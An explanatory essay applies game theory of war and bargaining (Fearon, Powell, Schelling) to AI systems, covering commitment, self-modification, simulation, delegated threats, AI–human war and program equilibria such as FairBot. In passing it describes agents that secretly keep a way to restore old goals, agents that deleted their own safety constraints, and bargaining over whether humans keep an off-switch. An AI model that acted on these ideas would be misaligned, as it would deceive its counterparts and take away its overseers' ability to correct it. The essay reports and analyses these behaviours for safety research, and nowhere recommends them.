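# Designing AI systems to avoid costly conflict: commitment, self-modification and credible communication

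## Why rational parties fight, and what a commitment changes

Avoiding costly conflict between AI systems is a research problem within AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. A costly conflict is a dispute whose outcome leaves every party worse off than some agreement they could have reached. Wars are usually costly conflicts, as are many strikes and lawsuits. AI systems could enter such disputes if companies or governments let them negotiate, make promises and answer threats, or if the systems came to pursue goals of their own. Researchers want to know which abilities and bargaining habits would help these disputes end well, and which would make them worse.

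Most of the concepts used here come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and from its use in the study of war. That research starts from the question of why two sides fight when fighting destroys things they both value and both usually know this beforehand. They could instead agree at the start on roughly what the fight would have given each of them, and keep what it would have destroyed.

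### The bargaining range

Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking the whole prize and loses 10 whether it wins or not, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each side. Together they can expect only 80, because the fight uses up 20. Any split that gives each side between 40 and 60 is better for both than fighting. Moving from the fight to such a split is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

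The political scientist James Fearon generalized the argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Let side A win with probability *p*, and let the two sides' costs, as fractions of the prize, be *c*A and *c*B. Side A prefers peace if its share is above *p* − *c*A, and side B prefers peace if A's share is below *p* + *c*B. The interval between those points is the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything. Unequal strength shifts the range but doesn't close it. For example, a side that would win nine fights out of ten, at a cost of 10% of the prize, will insist on at least 80% of it, and its opponent would rather concede that than fight.

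So the fact that both sides expected to gain from a war does little to explain it, since both could have gained more without fighting. Fearon set aside leaders who misjudge the costs of war and leaders who make others bear them, though both may be important in practice. He asked what could stop fully rational parties from settling, and considered three answers: private information that the parties have reason to misrepresent, an inability to commit to the settlement, and stakes that cannot be divided.

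### Private information

Private information is anything relevant to the bargain that only one side knows, such as its strength or resolve. In a variant of the example, B's cost of fighting is either 10 or 30, and only B knows which. A thinks there is a 60% chance that it is 30, and makes a single demand, which B can accept or fight over. If A demands 60, B accepts in either case. If A demands 80, B accepts when its cost is 30, because fighting would bring it only 20. When its cost is 10, B fights and A ends up with 40. The larger demand is worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64 to A on average, more than the certain 60, so A makes it and runs a 40% risk of war. Fearon proved that under broad conditions the best demand in such a model carries some risk of war, provided A's own costs are not too high.

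Asking B about its costs would not help. If B's cost were 30, it would do better by claiming 10, so A has no reason to believe that claim. Game theorists call messages that cost nothing to send and bind nobody "cheap talk". In Fearon's model, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, unless A chooses among demands at random. Fearon found this pattern in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German government had already told its ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect.

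A message carries information if sending it involves a sacrifice or risk that a less determined sender would not accept. Mobilising an army sends such a message, but it also makes war more likely. In other cases, revealing a military advantage would reduce it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate by describing its forces, because the Russians would not have believed the description, or by explaining its plan of attack, because the plan would then have been much less effective.

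Private information does not explain every war. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, pointed out that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually know each other's strength and resolve well. He also noted that in 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted. In standard private-information models, better knowledge of the opponent should have led to a settlement.

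### The inability to commit

Two sides can know everything about each other and still fight if one of them will later have reason to break the deal. Suppose the prize of 100 is now an income that arrives over many years, and that after the first year A's chance of winning a war will rise from 50% to 80%. From then on A can get 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 by fighting, so it will demand at least 70, leaving B at most 30. If A can make a final offer, as in Fearon's model, it will leave B only 10. Fighting now, while the odds are even, is worth 40 to B, so B attacks, although both sides would prefer an equal split that lasted. A could offer B the whole first year's income, but one year out of many is too little to make up the difference. B would have no reason to attack if A could bind itself now to moderate demands later.

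Fearon stressed that B in this position fears the peace it will have to accept, not an attack. Powell gave a general test, which is that bargaining breaks down when the growth in what one side can secure by fighting exceeds the surplus that peace preserves. Here A's war value grows from 40 to 70, a rise of 30, which exceeds the surplus of 100 − 80 = 20. The tipping point is a rise in A's chance of winning to 70%. With a smaller shift, say to 65%, peace depends on who has more bargaining power later, and a commitment by B could prevent war. Without one, A's final offer leaves B 25, so B attacks now. If B could bind itself to fight over anything less than 42, A would concede, because the 58 it would keep is better than the 55 it could expect from a war.

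A first-strike advantage creates the same difficulty even if nothing changes over time. If the attacker wins 65% of the time, a surprise attack is worth 55 to either side, and no split of 100 gives both sides 55. Fearon compared this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel but cannot trust each other not to shoot from behind. He doubted that first-strike advantages had often been so large. He thought they were more likely to narrow the range of workable deals and so aggravate other causes of war.

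Indivisible stakes also create a commitment problem. Fearon's example was the dispute over which prince should sit on the Spanish throne, which set off the Franco-Prussian war. He thought indivisibility was a logically sound explanation for war but rarely a convincing one, since parties can usually add side payments, link the issue to another, or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts. Powell argued that even when nobody can divide the prize of 100, the two sides can toss a coin for it. The toss is worth 50 to each and fighting is worth 40, so both prefer the toss. But the loser gets nothing and could still expect 40 from a war, so it may not honour the result. Powell concluded that there are two rationalist explanations of war, private information and the inability to commit. His argument is persuasive, since any fight over an indivisible object is itself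 a lottery, with the harm of fighting added.

### Two small games

Much of the later work on AI uses two games that are simpler than these bargaining models. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent (cooperate) or testify against the other (defect). The payoffs below come from Jesse Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and can be read as years in prison. The first player's payoff is listed first.

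| Prisoner's Dilemma | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Player 1 defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting saves a player a year in prison whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Both players would be better off if both cooperated, which makes mutual cooperation a Pareto improvement, but neither can bring it about alone.

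In Chicken two drivers head straight for each other. Each can swerve or keep going.

| Chicken | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Player 1 goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other does not, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. Equilibrium selection is the problem of which of several equilibria the players will settle on. If each driver plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, both go straight and crash. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. With these payoffs, each goes straight one time in ten, and they crash once in a hundred meetings. Players in a Prisoner's Dilemma do badly because the only stable outcome is a bad one, whereas players in Chicken can do badly because they disagree about which stable outcome to expect. Many disputes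 over how to divide a surplus resemble Chicken in this respect. In the first example, every split between 40 and 60 is better for both sides than fighting, but they can still fight over which split it should be.

### Binding oneself

A driver in Chicken can announce that it will go straight, but a driver who means to swerve could announce the same thing. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued that a bargainer can make such an announcement believable, and gain from it, by giving up options. In his example, one driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the other, seeing this, has to yield. Clifton uses the better-known version in which a driver throws the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver must then choose between swerving, for −1, and crashing, for −10, so the other driver swerves and the one without a wheel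 gets 1.

The step is a commitment, which binds an agent to a future action or rule of action, including one the agent would otherwise not want to carry out. It works if it is credible, meaning that the party it is meant to influence believes it with good reason. In Schelling's example, a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third person, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, and a seller who understands this can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

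Threats depend on commitment even more than offers do. Someone who threatens to ram another car unless it gives way would rather not do it, even after the other driver refuses. The Effective Altruism Foundation, which published a version of Clifton's agenda in instalments, set out the standard analysis, in which a rational threatener has no reason to carry out a threat that would also hurt them once the target has refused, so a rational target ignores it. If the threatener is committed to carrying out the threat, the target can no longer rely on this reasoning. The Foundation adds that people do not behave quite as predicted. In experiments, they commonly turn down an unfair share of a sum of money, even though refusing leaves them with nothing.

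Schelling also described the danger of commitment. He imagined a culture in which certain words bind the speaker absolutely, so the first party to make a firm offer wins. He then supposed that the parties bargain by post, so each may sign a binding letter before the other's arrives. Both are then committed to incompatible prices, and there is no sale. The equivalent in Chicken is that both drivers throw out their steering wheels and crash, for a payoff of −10 each. Throwing out the wheel helps a driver only if the other driver sees it in time and can still steer.

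A commitment also doesn't always help the agent that makes it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who commits to cooperating unconditionally gives the other no reason to cooperate. A conditional commitment, which depends on what the other side has committed to, can do better. If one player commits to cooperating only with players bound by a similar rule, the other has a reason to adopt such a rule. Societies also limit which commitments people can make. Clifton observes that enforceable contracts seem to have brought large gains from trade, but that the law generally doesn't let people arrange to be jailed for failing to carry out a threat. Schelling noted that the secret ballot protects voters from intimidation by leaving them no way to prove how they voted.

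### From war to the design of AI systems

Clifton's research agenda, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in January 2020, applies this theory to AI development. Clifton considers problems with credible commitment and private information the most plausible reasons why rational agents would fight, and examines how both change when the agents are AI systems that may be better than people at binding themselves, changing themselves and modelling one another. Developers' design decisions influence how transparent a system is to its counterparts, what it can commit to and how it responds to threats, and early decisions may limit what is possible later. Clifton did not expect peaceful bargaining to emerge by default, because human overseers may dictate poor strategies, training may produce humanlike habits such as spiteful refusal, and even fully rational systems may select different equilibria.

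Developers would want such a system to handle conflict competently, which means reaching good agreements without being exploitable and without avoidable destruction. In Chicken, a system that always swerves never crashes, but any opponent that knows its policy can exploit it. Always going straight beats every opponent that yields, but it leads to an avoidable crash when the system meets a copy of itself, and each loses 10.

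## How AI bargainers could differ from people

Fearon and Powell wrote about governments, which need days or weeks to decide, exist in a single copy and cannot rewrite their own motives. Software need not have any of these limits, and its owner can delegate a decision to it and then give up the power to interfere. These differences affect how well two sides can know each other and how firmly they can commit, and they can make peace more or less likely.

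### Speed

An AI system can read an offer, work out a reply and act on it before a person has noticed the offer. Two such systems could try out thousands of proposals before either had a reason to fight, though speed would not make their claims or promises more credible. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) add in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a robust system could take in more information than a human leader and judge its own uncertainty better, and so avoid some of the errors that escalate human conflicts.

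Speed can also make commitment problems worse. An attack that succeeds before the victim can respond gives the attacker a first-strike advantage. Speed also leaves little room for human judgement. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects fast AI decisions to force people to decide hastily and make more mistakes. Hammond and colleagues describe how, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. The operators had one minute to overrule the system and chose to trust it.

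A fast AI system doesn't have to bargain fast. Two equally fast systems are in much the same position relative to each other as two slow people. The problem is that a machine can act faster than its supervisors can follow. Owners can give supervisors time to catch up by making the machine wait, much as a temporary halt interrupted trading in the American stock market crash of May 2010. They may not want to, since pausing puts them at a disadvantage if the rival doesn't pause too.

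### Copying

Anyone with an AI system's files can run it repeatedly, so a rival with a copy can test how the system will behave. In the earlier example, A did not know whether fighting would cost B 10 or 30, so it demanded 80 and ran a 40% risk of war. If A had a copy of B's negotiating system, it could test the demand on that copy first. It would then demand 80 when B's cost is 30 and 60 when it is 10, and B would accept in both cases. A's average gain would rise from 64 to 72, and B would be no worse off than before.

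If B expects the test, it could instead build a negotiator that fights over any demand above 50, however much it would lose by fighting, and the test would reveal that too. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) likens simulation to credible commitment, except that one player decides whether to spend resources on letting the other commit. So copying can expose private information and make a hard bargaining position believable.

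A copy is a reliable guide only if it does what the original will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) studies agents that can randomise in ways the simulator cannot predict. In Chicken, repeated tests of such a driver might show that it goes straight one time in ten, but not whether it will go straight this time. Owners also have good reason to keep rivals from getting the files needed to copy their systems.

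An AI system may also bargain with a copy of itself. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could reason that its copy will choose as it does, so it should cooperate, because mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. The same reasoning would lead two copies to swerve in Chicken. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since neither choice causes the other. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) proves that agents that aren't exact copies, and see only a single number for how similar they are, can reach the same cooperative outcomes as agents with full access to each other's code. In the paper's experiments, simple machine-learning methods learned to cooperate. Cooperation based on similarity would help most where many people use the same few models, and least between rivals who each train their own.

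### Editing one's own goals

An agent normally has good reason to keep its goals, because it judges any change by the goals it already has. A system that wants paperclips will usually not switch to wanting thumbtacks, since switching would lead to fewer paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops an exception that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro pointed out in 2008. If others can see what an agent wants and treat it accordingly, adopting new goals may advance its old goals more than keeping them would. The agent must expect the change to advance its old goals, it must care how others treat it, and they must be able to observe its goals at least in part.

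Suppose one agent demands 5 units of value from another and threatens to make the other lose 20 if it refuses. The threatener would lose 10 by carrying out the threat.

| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Target pays | 5 | −5 |
| Target refuses, threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |
| Target refuses, threatener carries out the threat | −10 | −20 |

After a refusal, the threatener would rather do nothing and get 0 than punish and get −10, so the target does not believe the threat and refuses. If the threatener visibly edits its goals so that punishing a refusal is worth +1 to it, it would punish, because 1 is better than 0. The target then does better to pay 5 than to lose 20. By its old goals, the threatener gains 5, and it never has to carry out the punishment that would lose it 10. The edit must reward punishment only after a refusal. If punishing were worth +1 whatever the target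 did, the threatener would take the money and punish anyway, so the target would have no reason to pay.

The target can also edit itself so that yielding is worse for it than any punishment. Miller and colleagues expect blackmailers to leave such an agent alone if they know about the edit. But if the threatener doesn't find out in time, the target refuses, the threatener punishes it, and they end up with −20 and −10 by the goals they started with. Ordinary bargaining can fail in the same way. In their example, two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that cannot bear to receive less than 80% will probably get its $80 from a flexible opponent, but two such agents will get nothing because they can't agree on a split.

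Self-modification would make promises believable in the same way, so it would directly remedy the inability to commit. In the earlier example of shifting power, A could visibly edit itself to want no more than an equal split. B would then not attack, and A would get 50 instead of the 40 it can expect from war.

An agent could also edit itself so that it cannot lie, which would ease the problem of private information but can leave the agent worse off. Miller and colleagues imagine an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids only the surrounding fields if it cannot tell which it faces. An agent known to be honest will announce that its castle is strong whenever that is true, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak, and the agent loses it half the time. If the agent can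 lie, the attacker has no reason to believe it and raids only the fields. The honest agent therefore does worse on average if losing the castle is more than twice as bad as a raid. An agent may still face pressure to make the edit, because others will wonder why it declined.

All this assumes that others can see the edit. Early writing on AI safety often pictured systems with compact, readable goals, but present systems are large neural networks whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Anni Leskelä suggests that people could turn out to be much better at establishing credibility than independently trained AI systems, because all humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to social life. The Effective Altruism Foundation observes that AI systems lack signals such as visible anger. Leskelä also thinks that advanced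 systems might eventually rebuild themselves in a more readable form. The first capable systems would then be poor at making commitments, and their successors much better.

### The undoing problem

If an agent can reverse an edit to itself, the edit doesn't bind it. How serious this is depends partly on what the agent changed. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) models changes to an agent's policy, meaning what it will do, separately from changes to its utility function, meaning what it wants. If the threatener changes only its policy, so that it punishes every refusal, it still values carrying out the punishment at −10. It will change the policy back when the target refuses, and a target that foresees this will refuse. If the threatener instead changes its utility function so that it values carrying out the punishment at +1, it has no such reason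 to change back.

Even so, a change of goals may not last. Miller and colleagues point out that an agent would serve its old goals even better if it could win others' trust without really changing. It might hide a program that later restores those goals, even though the edited agent would not want them back. The edited agent would have to spend resources searching for such a program, and its partners would trust it less because one might exist. Inspecting the agent may not remove this doubt because, as Leskelä notes, it could have secretly altered something in its surroundings before the edit.

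Honest edits can also go wrong. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a system that wants paperclips allies itself with one that wants thumbtacks, and both secure the alliance by adopting goals that value the two products equally. They then meet a powerful third system that likes thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Agreeing makes sense under their mixed goals, so the first system ends up hating paperclips after two changes that it made willingly. It could have protected itself by ruling out any later change that would be a loss by its original goals. But the easier an agent's old goals make it to alter its new ones, the less its partners can rely on the new goals.

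People often keep promises because they will need others' trust again. An AI agent that can break a promise and then modify itself to become trustworthy has less to lose, so others have less reason to rely on its concern for its reputation.

Something must therefore prevent the agent from editing itself again. The agent could destroy its means of editing itself, or hand them to a party with no stake in the dispute. Either step also prevents corrections, so a threat based on a mistake stays in force.

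Agents can limit what they risk by binding themselves in small steps, so that neither has to commit fully before the other has done anything. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gives an example in *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*. In his Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Two programs, Red and Blue, take turns adding lines of code, which must be permanent. Each line makes a program cooperate with 40% probability and otherwise go on to its next line. If Red adds a line and Blue refuses to follow, Red defects with the remaining 60% probability, so Blue can expect at most 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. If both keep adding lines, their expected payoffs approach 2.

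### Self-modification in present models

A current language model has no file that lists its goals. Its developer, or the model itself if it has the necessary access, can change it by fine-tuning (further training that alters the network's numbers) or by rewriting the instructions it reads before each task. They can also change the scaffolding, the software that stores the model's memories and carries out its actions, or build a successor to make the decision instead. Whoever controls the files can usually reverse any of these changes by restoring an earlier version. The undoing problem therefore applies in full, and a counterpart has to trust the operator as well as the model.

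Some experiments suggest that much of what keeps an AI agent to a plan lies outside the model. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) reports that when the store holding an agent's commitments was removed and nothing else was changed, the agent abandoned its own plan at essentially every step. This is only indirect evidence about bargaining, because the agents achieved nothing on their tasks and sticking to a plan is easier than keeping a promise that has become a disadvantage.

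Restoring one part of an agent may not restore its behaviour. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a small experiment on an agent whose description of itself called for careful, cautious reasoning. The description was changed to call for decisive answers with few caveats, and the agent built up memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. When the original description was restored but the memories were left in place, the agent still showed the edited traits. A rival who read only the description would have misjudged the agent, as would an owner who thought the change had been undone.

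Agents can also escape a constraint for reasons unrelated to bargaining. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how biases that build up in an agent's memory can move the agent away from its original instructions. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), agents that could rewrite their own code deleted their safety constraints in early experiments to work faster. A commitment stored where the agent can edit it is therefore unsafe even if the agent has no wish to cheat.

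### Delegation

People can commit themselves by handing a decision to an AI system. Hammond and colleagues think such systems could carry out agreements with complicated conditions, including some that ordinary contracts leave unspecified. A system could also bind itself to erase whatever a partner reveals to it, which no person can reliably do. This would make sharing private information safer.

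Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use", because whatever makes a promise believable can also make a threat believable. Ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays, works better if the attacker can commit to restoring the data. States or groups with AI-controlled weapons might use coercion more often if they could tie credible threats to elaborate demands. Even a generous commitment can hurt its maker if others can adapt to it. Hammond and colleagues give the example of the restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose endless shrimp offer some have blamed for its bankruptcy.

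Removing people from the decision makes threats more believable. If a person must confirm a threat that costs 10 to carry out, as in the table above, the target can expect that person to back down. The target can't expect this of a machine that acts without confirmation. Hammond and colleagues conclude that such commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives rivals a reason to delegate more to AI. Their historical example is the Soviet Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had disabled the country's leaders. The feature meant to guarantee retaliation would also have left little chance to stop it after a false alarm. If several parties delegate in this way, they may also race to commit first, or bind themselves to incompatible demands.

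Delegating a threat to an AI system does not always bind the owner, however. An owner who can still switch the system off has committed to very little, and a target that knows this may defy the threat. An owner who gives up the switch must trust the system to act only in the intended cases, and a cautious government may prefer a less credible threat to that risk. Similarly, an AI system that builds a successor can design it so that others can inspect it, but if the original system survives and keeps control, it can replace the successor when its commitments become inconvenient.

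### War between AIs and humans

Goldstein uses Fearon's bargaining model to argue that war between AIs and humanity is a serious possibility. He considers AI systems that have goals that conflict with human ones, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as humanity. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would not need to bargain.

Goldstein expects AIs and people to disagree about who would win a war. In the earlier example, where fighting costs each side 10 out of 100, if both sides put their own chances at 70%, each would expect 60 from war, and no split could satisfy both. Test scores are a poor guide to how an AI would fare in a war, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Goldstein grants that the two sides might find the outcome equally hard to predict and so not disagree. But he thinks that AIs and people may analyse evidence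 differently, that people may refuse to take AI opponents seriously, and that bluffing works better when so little is certain.

Goldstein also expects rapid shifts in power. AI systems improve, sometimes suddenly, as developers use more data and computing power, and they could eventually improve themselves. People would then have reason to fight before AI systems gained the advantage, as B did in the example of shifting power. Some of the likely disputes are also about power. If the two sides bargain over whether an AI may improve itself, or whether people may keep an off-switch, any compromise makes one side stronger in the next round of bargaining.

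If war began, the sides might find it hard to limit. In Goldstein's model, each gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does, but a side that holds back alone gets nothing. Human enemies have often settled on limits with the help of focal points, obvious stopping places such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no civilians or territory for humans to spare in return, and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

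Some of these arguments depend more than others on AIs being unlike people. The argument about power shifts barely depends on this, since it would apply to any party whose power grew fast enough. But it assumes that the growing party cannot bind its future self. If an AI could make a visible and lasting edit to its goals, the argument would be much weaker, and this difference from people would help avoid conflict.

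Unfamiliarity makes AI capabilities harder to judge, but people can test copies of a system, which they cannot do with a foreign army. Doubt about the outcome can also discourage war. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI that might defeat humanity, but could not be confident of it, has less reason to fight and more to cooperate. Goldstein has AIs in this middle range of power in mind, so his argument works only if at least one side is overconfident, not just uncertain.

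The argument about focal points depends most on the differences between AIs and people, and it is more about how far a war would spread than whether one would start. Goldstein thinks people could create some of the missing symmetry, for instance by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. Two AI systems with different owners would probably already be similar in many ways.

Goldstein generally advises making AIs more like people. Conitzer doubts that similarity, or even nearly identical goals, would be enough. In his example, two agents each supply part of a service, and the worse part sets the quality of the whole. Both care mainly about overall quality, but each gains a little by supplying the worse part. If both choose a quality of 100, each gets 111. Either could get 112 by dropping to 90, and they keep undercutting each other until both choose 0 and get 11. Conitzer is interested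 in remedies that use abilities people lack, such as letting the other side read one's code. These suit disputes between AI systems better than the conflict between AIs and people that Goldstein fears, because people cannot offer their own code in return.

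## Formal models of programs that read each other

Conitzer's suggestion that AI systems let each other read their code has an exact mathematical form. Take an ordinary game in which player 1 chooses an action *a*₁, player 2 chooses *a*₂, and player 1 receives *u*₁(*a*₁, *a*₂). In the program game built on it, which some authors call an open-source game, each player submits a program instead of an action. Each program reads the text of the other and then outputs an action, or a probability for each action. If the players submit *p*₁ and *p*₂, player 1's payoff is

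*U*₁(*p*₁, *p*₂) = *u*₁(*p*₁(*p*₂), *p*₂(*p*₁)),

where *p*₁(*p*₂) is the action that *p*₁ outputs after reading *p*₂. Player 2's payoff has the same form.

A pair of programs (*p*₁, *p*₂) is a program equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that *U*₁(*p*₁, *p*₂) ≥ *U*₁(*q*, *p*₂) for every program *q* that player 1 could submit, and likewise for player 2. Tennenholtz introduced the concept in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Every program has to stop and output something. Tennenholtz ensured this by using a programming language without loops, while *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) also allows a program that never stops to be treated as if it had defected.

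In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, switching from cooperating to defecting does not change the other player's action. In the program game, the switch changes the text that the other program reads, so the other program can respond to it. A player can therefore make a conditional commitment by submitting a program. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, however, because a program can ignore its input and always defect, and the best reply to such a program is to defect as well. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove that programs that ignore their input likewise preserve every equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises.

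### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma compares the two programs' texts, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and each gets −1 under the prison terms used earlier. A player who submits anything else against it gets −2 at best, because it defects. The idea is older than Tennenholtz's work, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* traces it to papers from 1984 and 1988.

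The program's weakness is that it compares texts and ignores behaviour. If one player adds a comment, a note for human readers that the computer skips, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. Two programmers who had the same idea but wrote it down differently would get −2 each. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

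### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues studied a program called FairBot, which responds to what its opponent will do, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Such a system can describe programs and proofs by encoding them as numbers.

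If the formal system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, because no proof exists that the program cooperates. A player who switches to a defecting program therefore gets −2 instead of −1.

It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and the other's cooperation depends in turn on a proof about the first. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the matter. Suppose a formal system can prove that a certain statement would be true if there were a proof of it. Löb showed that the system can then prove the statement itself. Write □φ for "there is a proof of φ" and *S* ⊢ φ for "the system *S* proves φ". The theorem is:

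if *S* ⊢ (□φ → φ), then *S* ⊢ φ.

The condition is hard to meet, because even a reliable system generally cannot prove that its own proofs are reliable. Two FairBots meet it because of how they work. Let *A* be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and *B* the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The first FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of *B*, and the second if there is a proof of *A*. So □*B* → *A* and □*A* → *B*.
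2. A proof of "*A* and *B*" would yield a proof of each part, and both programs would then cooperate. So □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*).
3. The formal system can verify both of these steps, so by Löb's theorem it proves *A* ∧ *B*.
4. Both searches find a proof, and both programs cooperate.

The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same text, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate.

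A real program can't search for a proof forever. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent will cooperate. They show that two DUPOCs cooperate if *k* is large enough. If *k* is too small, DUPOC defects even against a program that always cooperates, because the proof is longer than *k* characters. Searching for a proof by trying every possible text in alphabetical order also takes time that grows exponentially with the proof's length. Critch and colleagues point out that the programs could start by checking a ready-made proof of mutual cooperation and finish in a fraction of a second, but the programmers would need to have foreseen what kind of program theirs would meet. DUPOC also defects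 against an opponent that would have cooperated but whose code is too tangled to analyse.

Barasz and colleagues criticized FairBot for a different reason. It cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, even though defecting against them would bring 0 instead of −1. Their PrudentBot therefore also requires a proof that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. Duclaux and colleagues built a version with a limited search, but nobody knows whether two copies of it cooperate. The answer depends on whether a search can establish, within its own length limit, that another search of the same length will fail, which is an unsolved problem in logic.

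### Cooperating on the result of a simulation

A program could also run its opponent and copy what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and copies that action. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but each has a chance ε of ending the chain by cooperating. Every program earlier in the chain then copies that cooperation, so both players' programs cooperate. Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move.

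Suppose that ε is 0.05 and the opponent always defects. The program cooperates 5% of the time and defects otherwise, so the opponent gets 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × (−2) = −1.9 on average, compared with −1 for cooperating. With these payoffs, defecting is better for the opponent than cooperating only if ε is above one half. The opponent can't avoid this loss by cooperating only in simulations, because it reads the same text in a simulation as in the real game.

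The program only runs its opponent, so comments and tangled code in the opponent's source don't matter. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, programs of this kind can also cooperate in equilibrium with programs that search for proofs. However, they sometimes cooperate with defectors, and they need a good deal of computing. When two copies meet with ε at 0.05, each player needs an average of 19 nested simulations. A smaller ε reduces cooperation with defectors but increases the number of simulations.

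### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz showed that the exact-copy method works far beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. His theorem uses each player's guaranteed minimum, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who replies as well as possible. For player 1 in a two-player game it is

*v*₁ = min over *s*₂ of max over *s*₁ of *u*₁(*s*₁, *s*₂),

where the strategies *s*₁ and *s*₂ may involve randomising. The minimum is −2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken it is −1, because a driver can always swerve when the other goes straight. According to the theorem, the payoffs that players can get in a program equilibrium are exactly those that some choice of strategies produces and that give every player at least its minimum. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, after similar ones about repeated games.

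In the proof, all the players submit the same program, which can be written for any outcome that meets these conditions. The program contains each player's part in the outcome and, for each player, the strategies by which the others can hold that player to its minimum. When it runs, it compares the submitted texts. If they are identical, it plays its own part in the outcome. If one player's text differs, it plays its part in holding that player to the minimum, so the player gains nothing by deviating. Conversely, no two-player equilibrium can give a player less than its minimum, because that player could submit a program that ignores the opponent and plays the safest strategy. Fortnow (2008) proved a more general theorem for a model in which computing time reduces the payoffs.

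The theorem helps less than it seems to, because it permits so many outcomes, including costly conflict. In Chicken, both drivers swerving can be a program equilibrium, and so can either driver swerving alone. In a much worse equilibrium, both programs go straight with a probability of 30%, so they crash in 9% of their meetings and each driver gets −0.9 on average. Neither driver can do better by submitting a different program, because the opponent's program would then go straight every time and leave the deviator with −1 at best.

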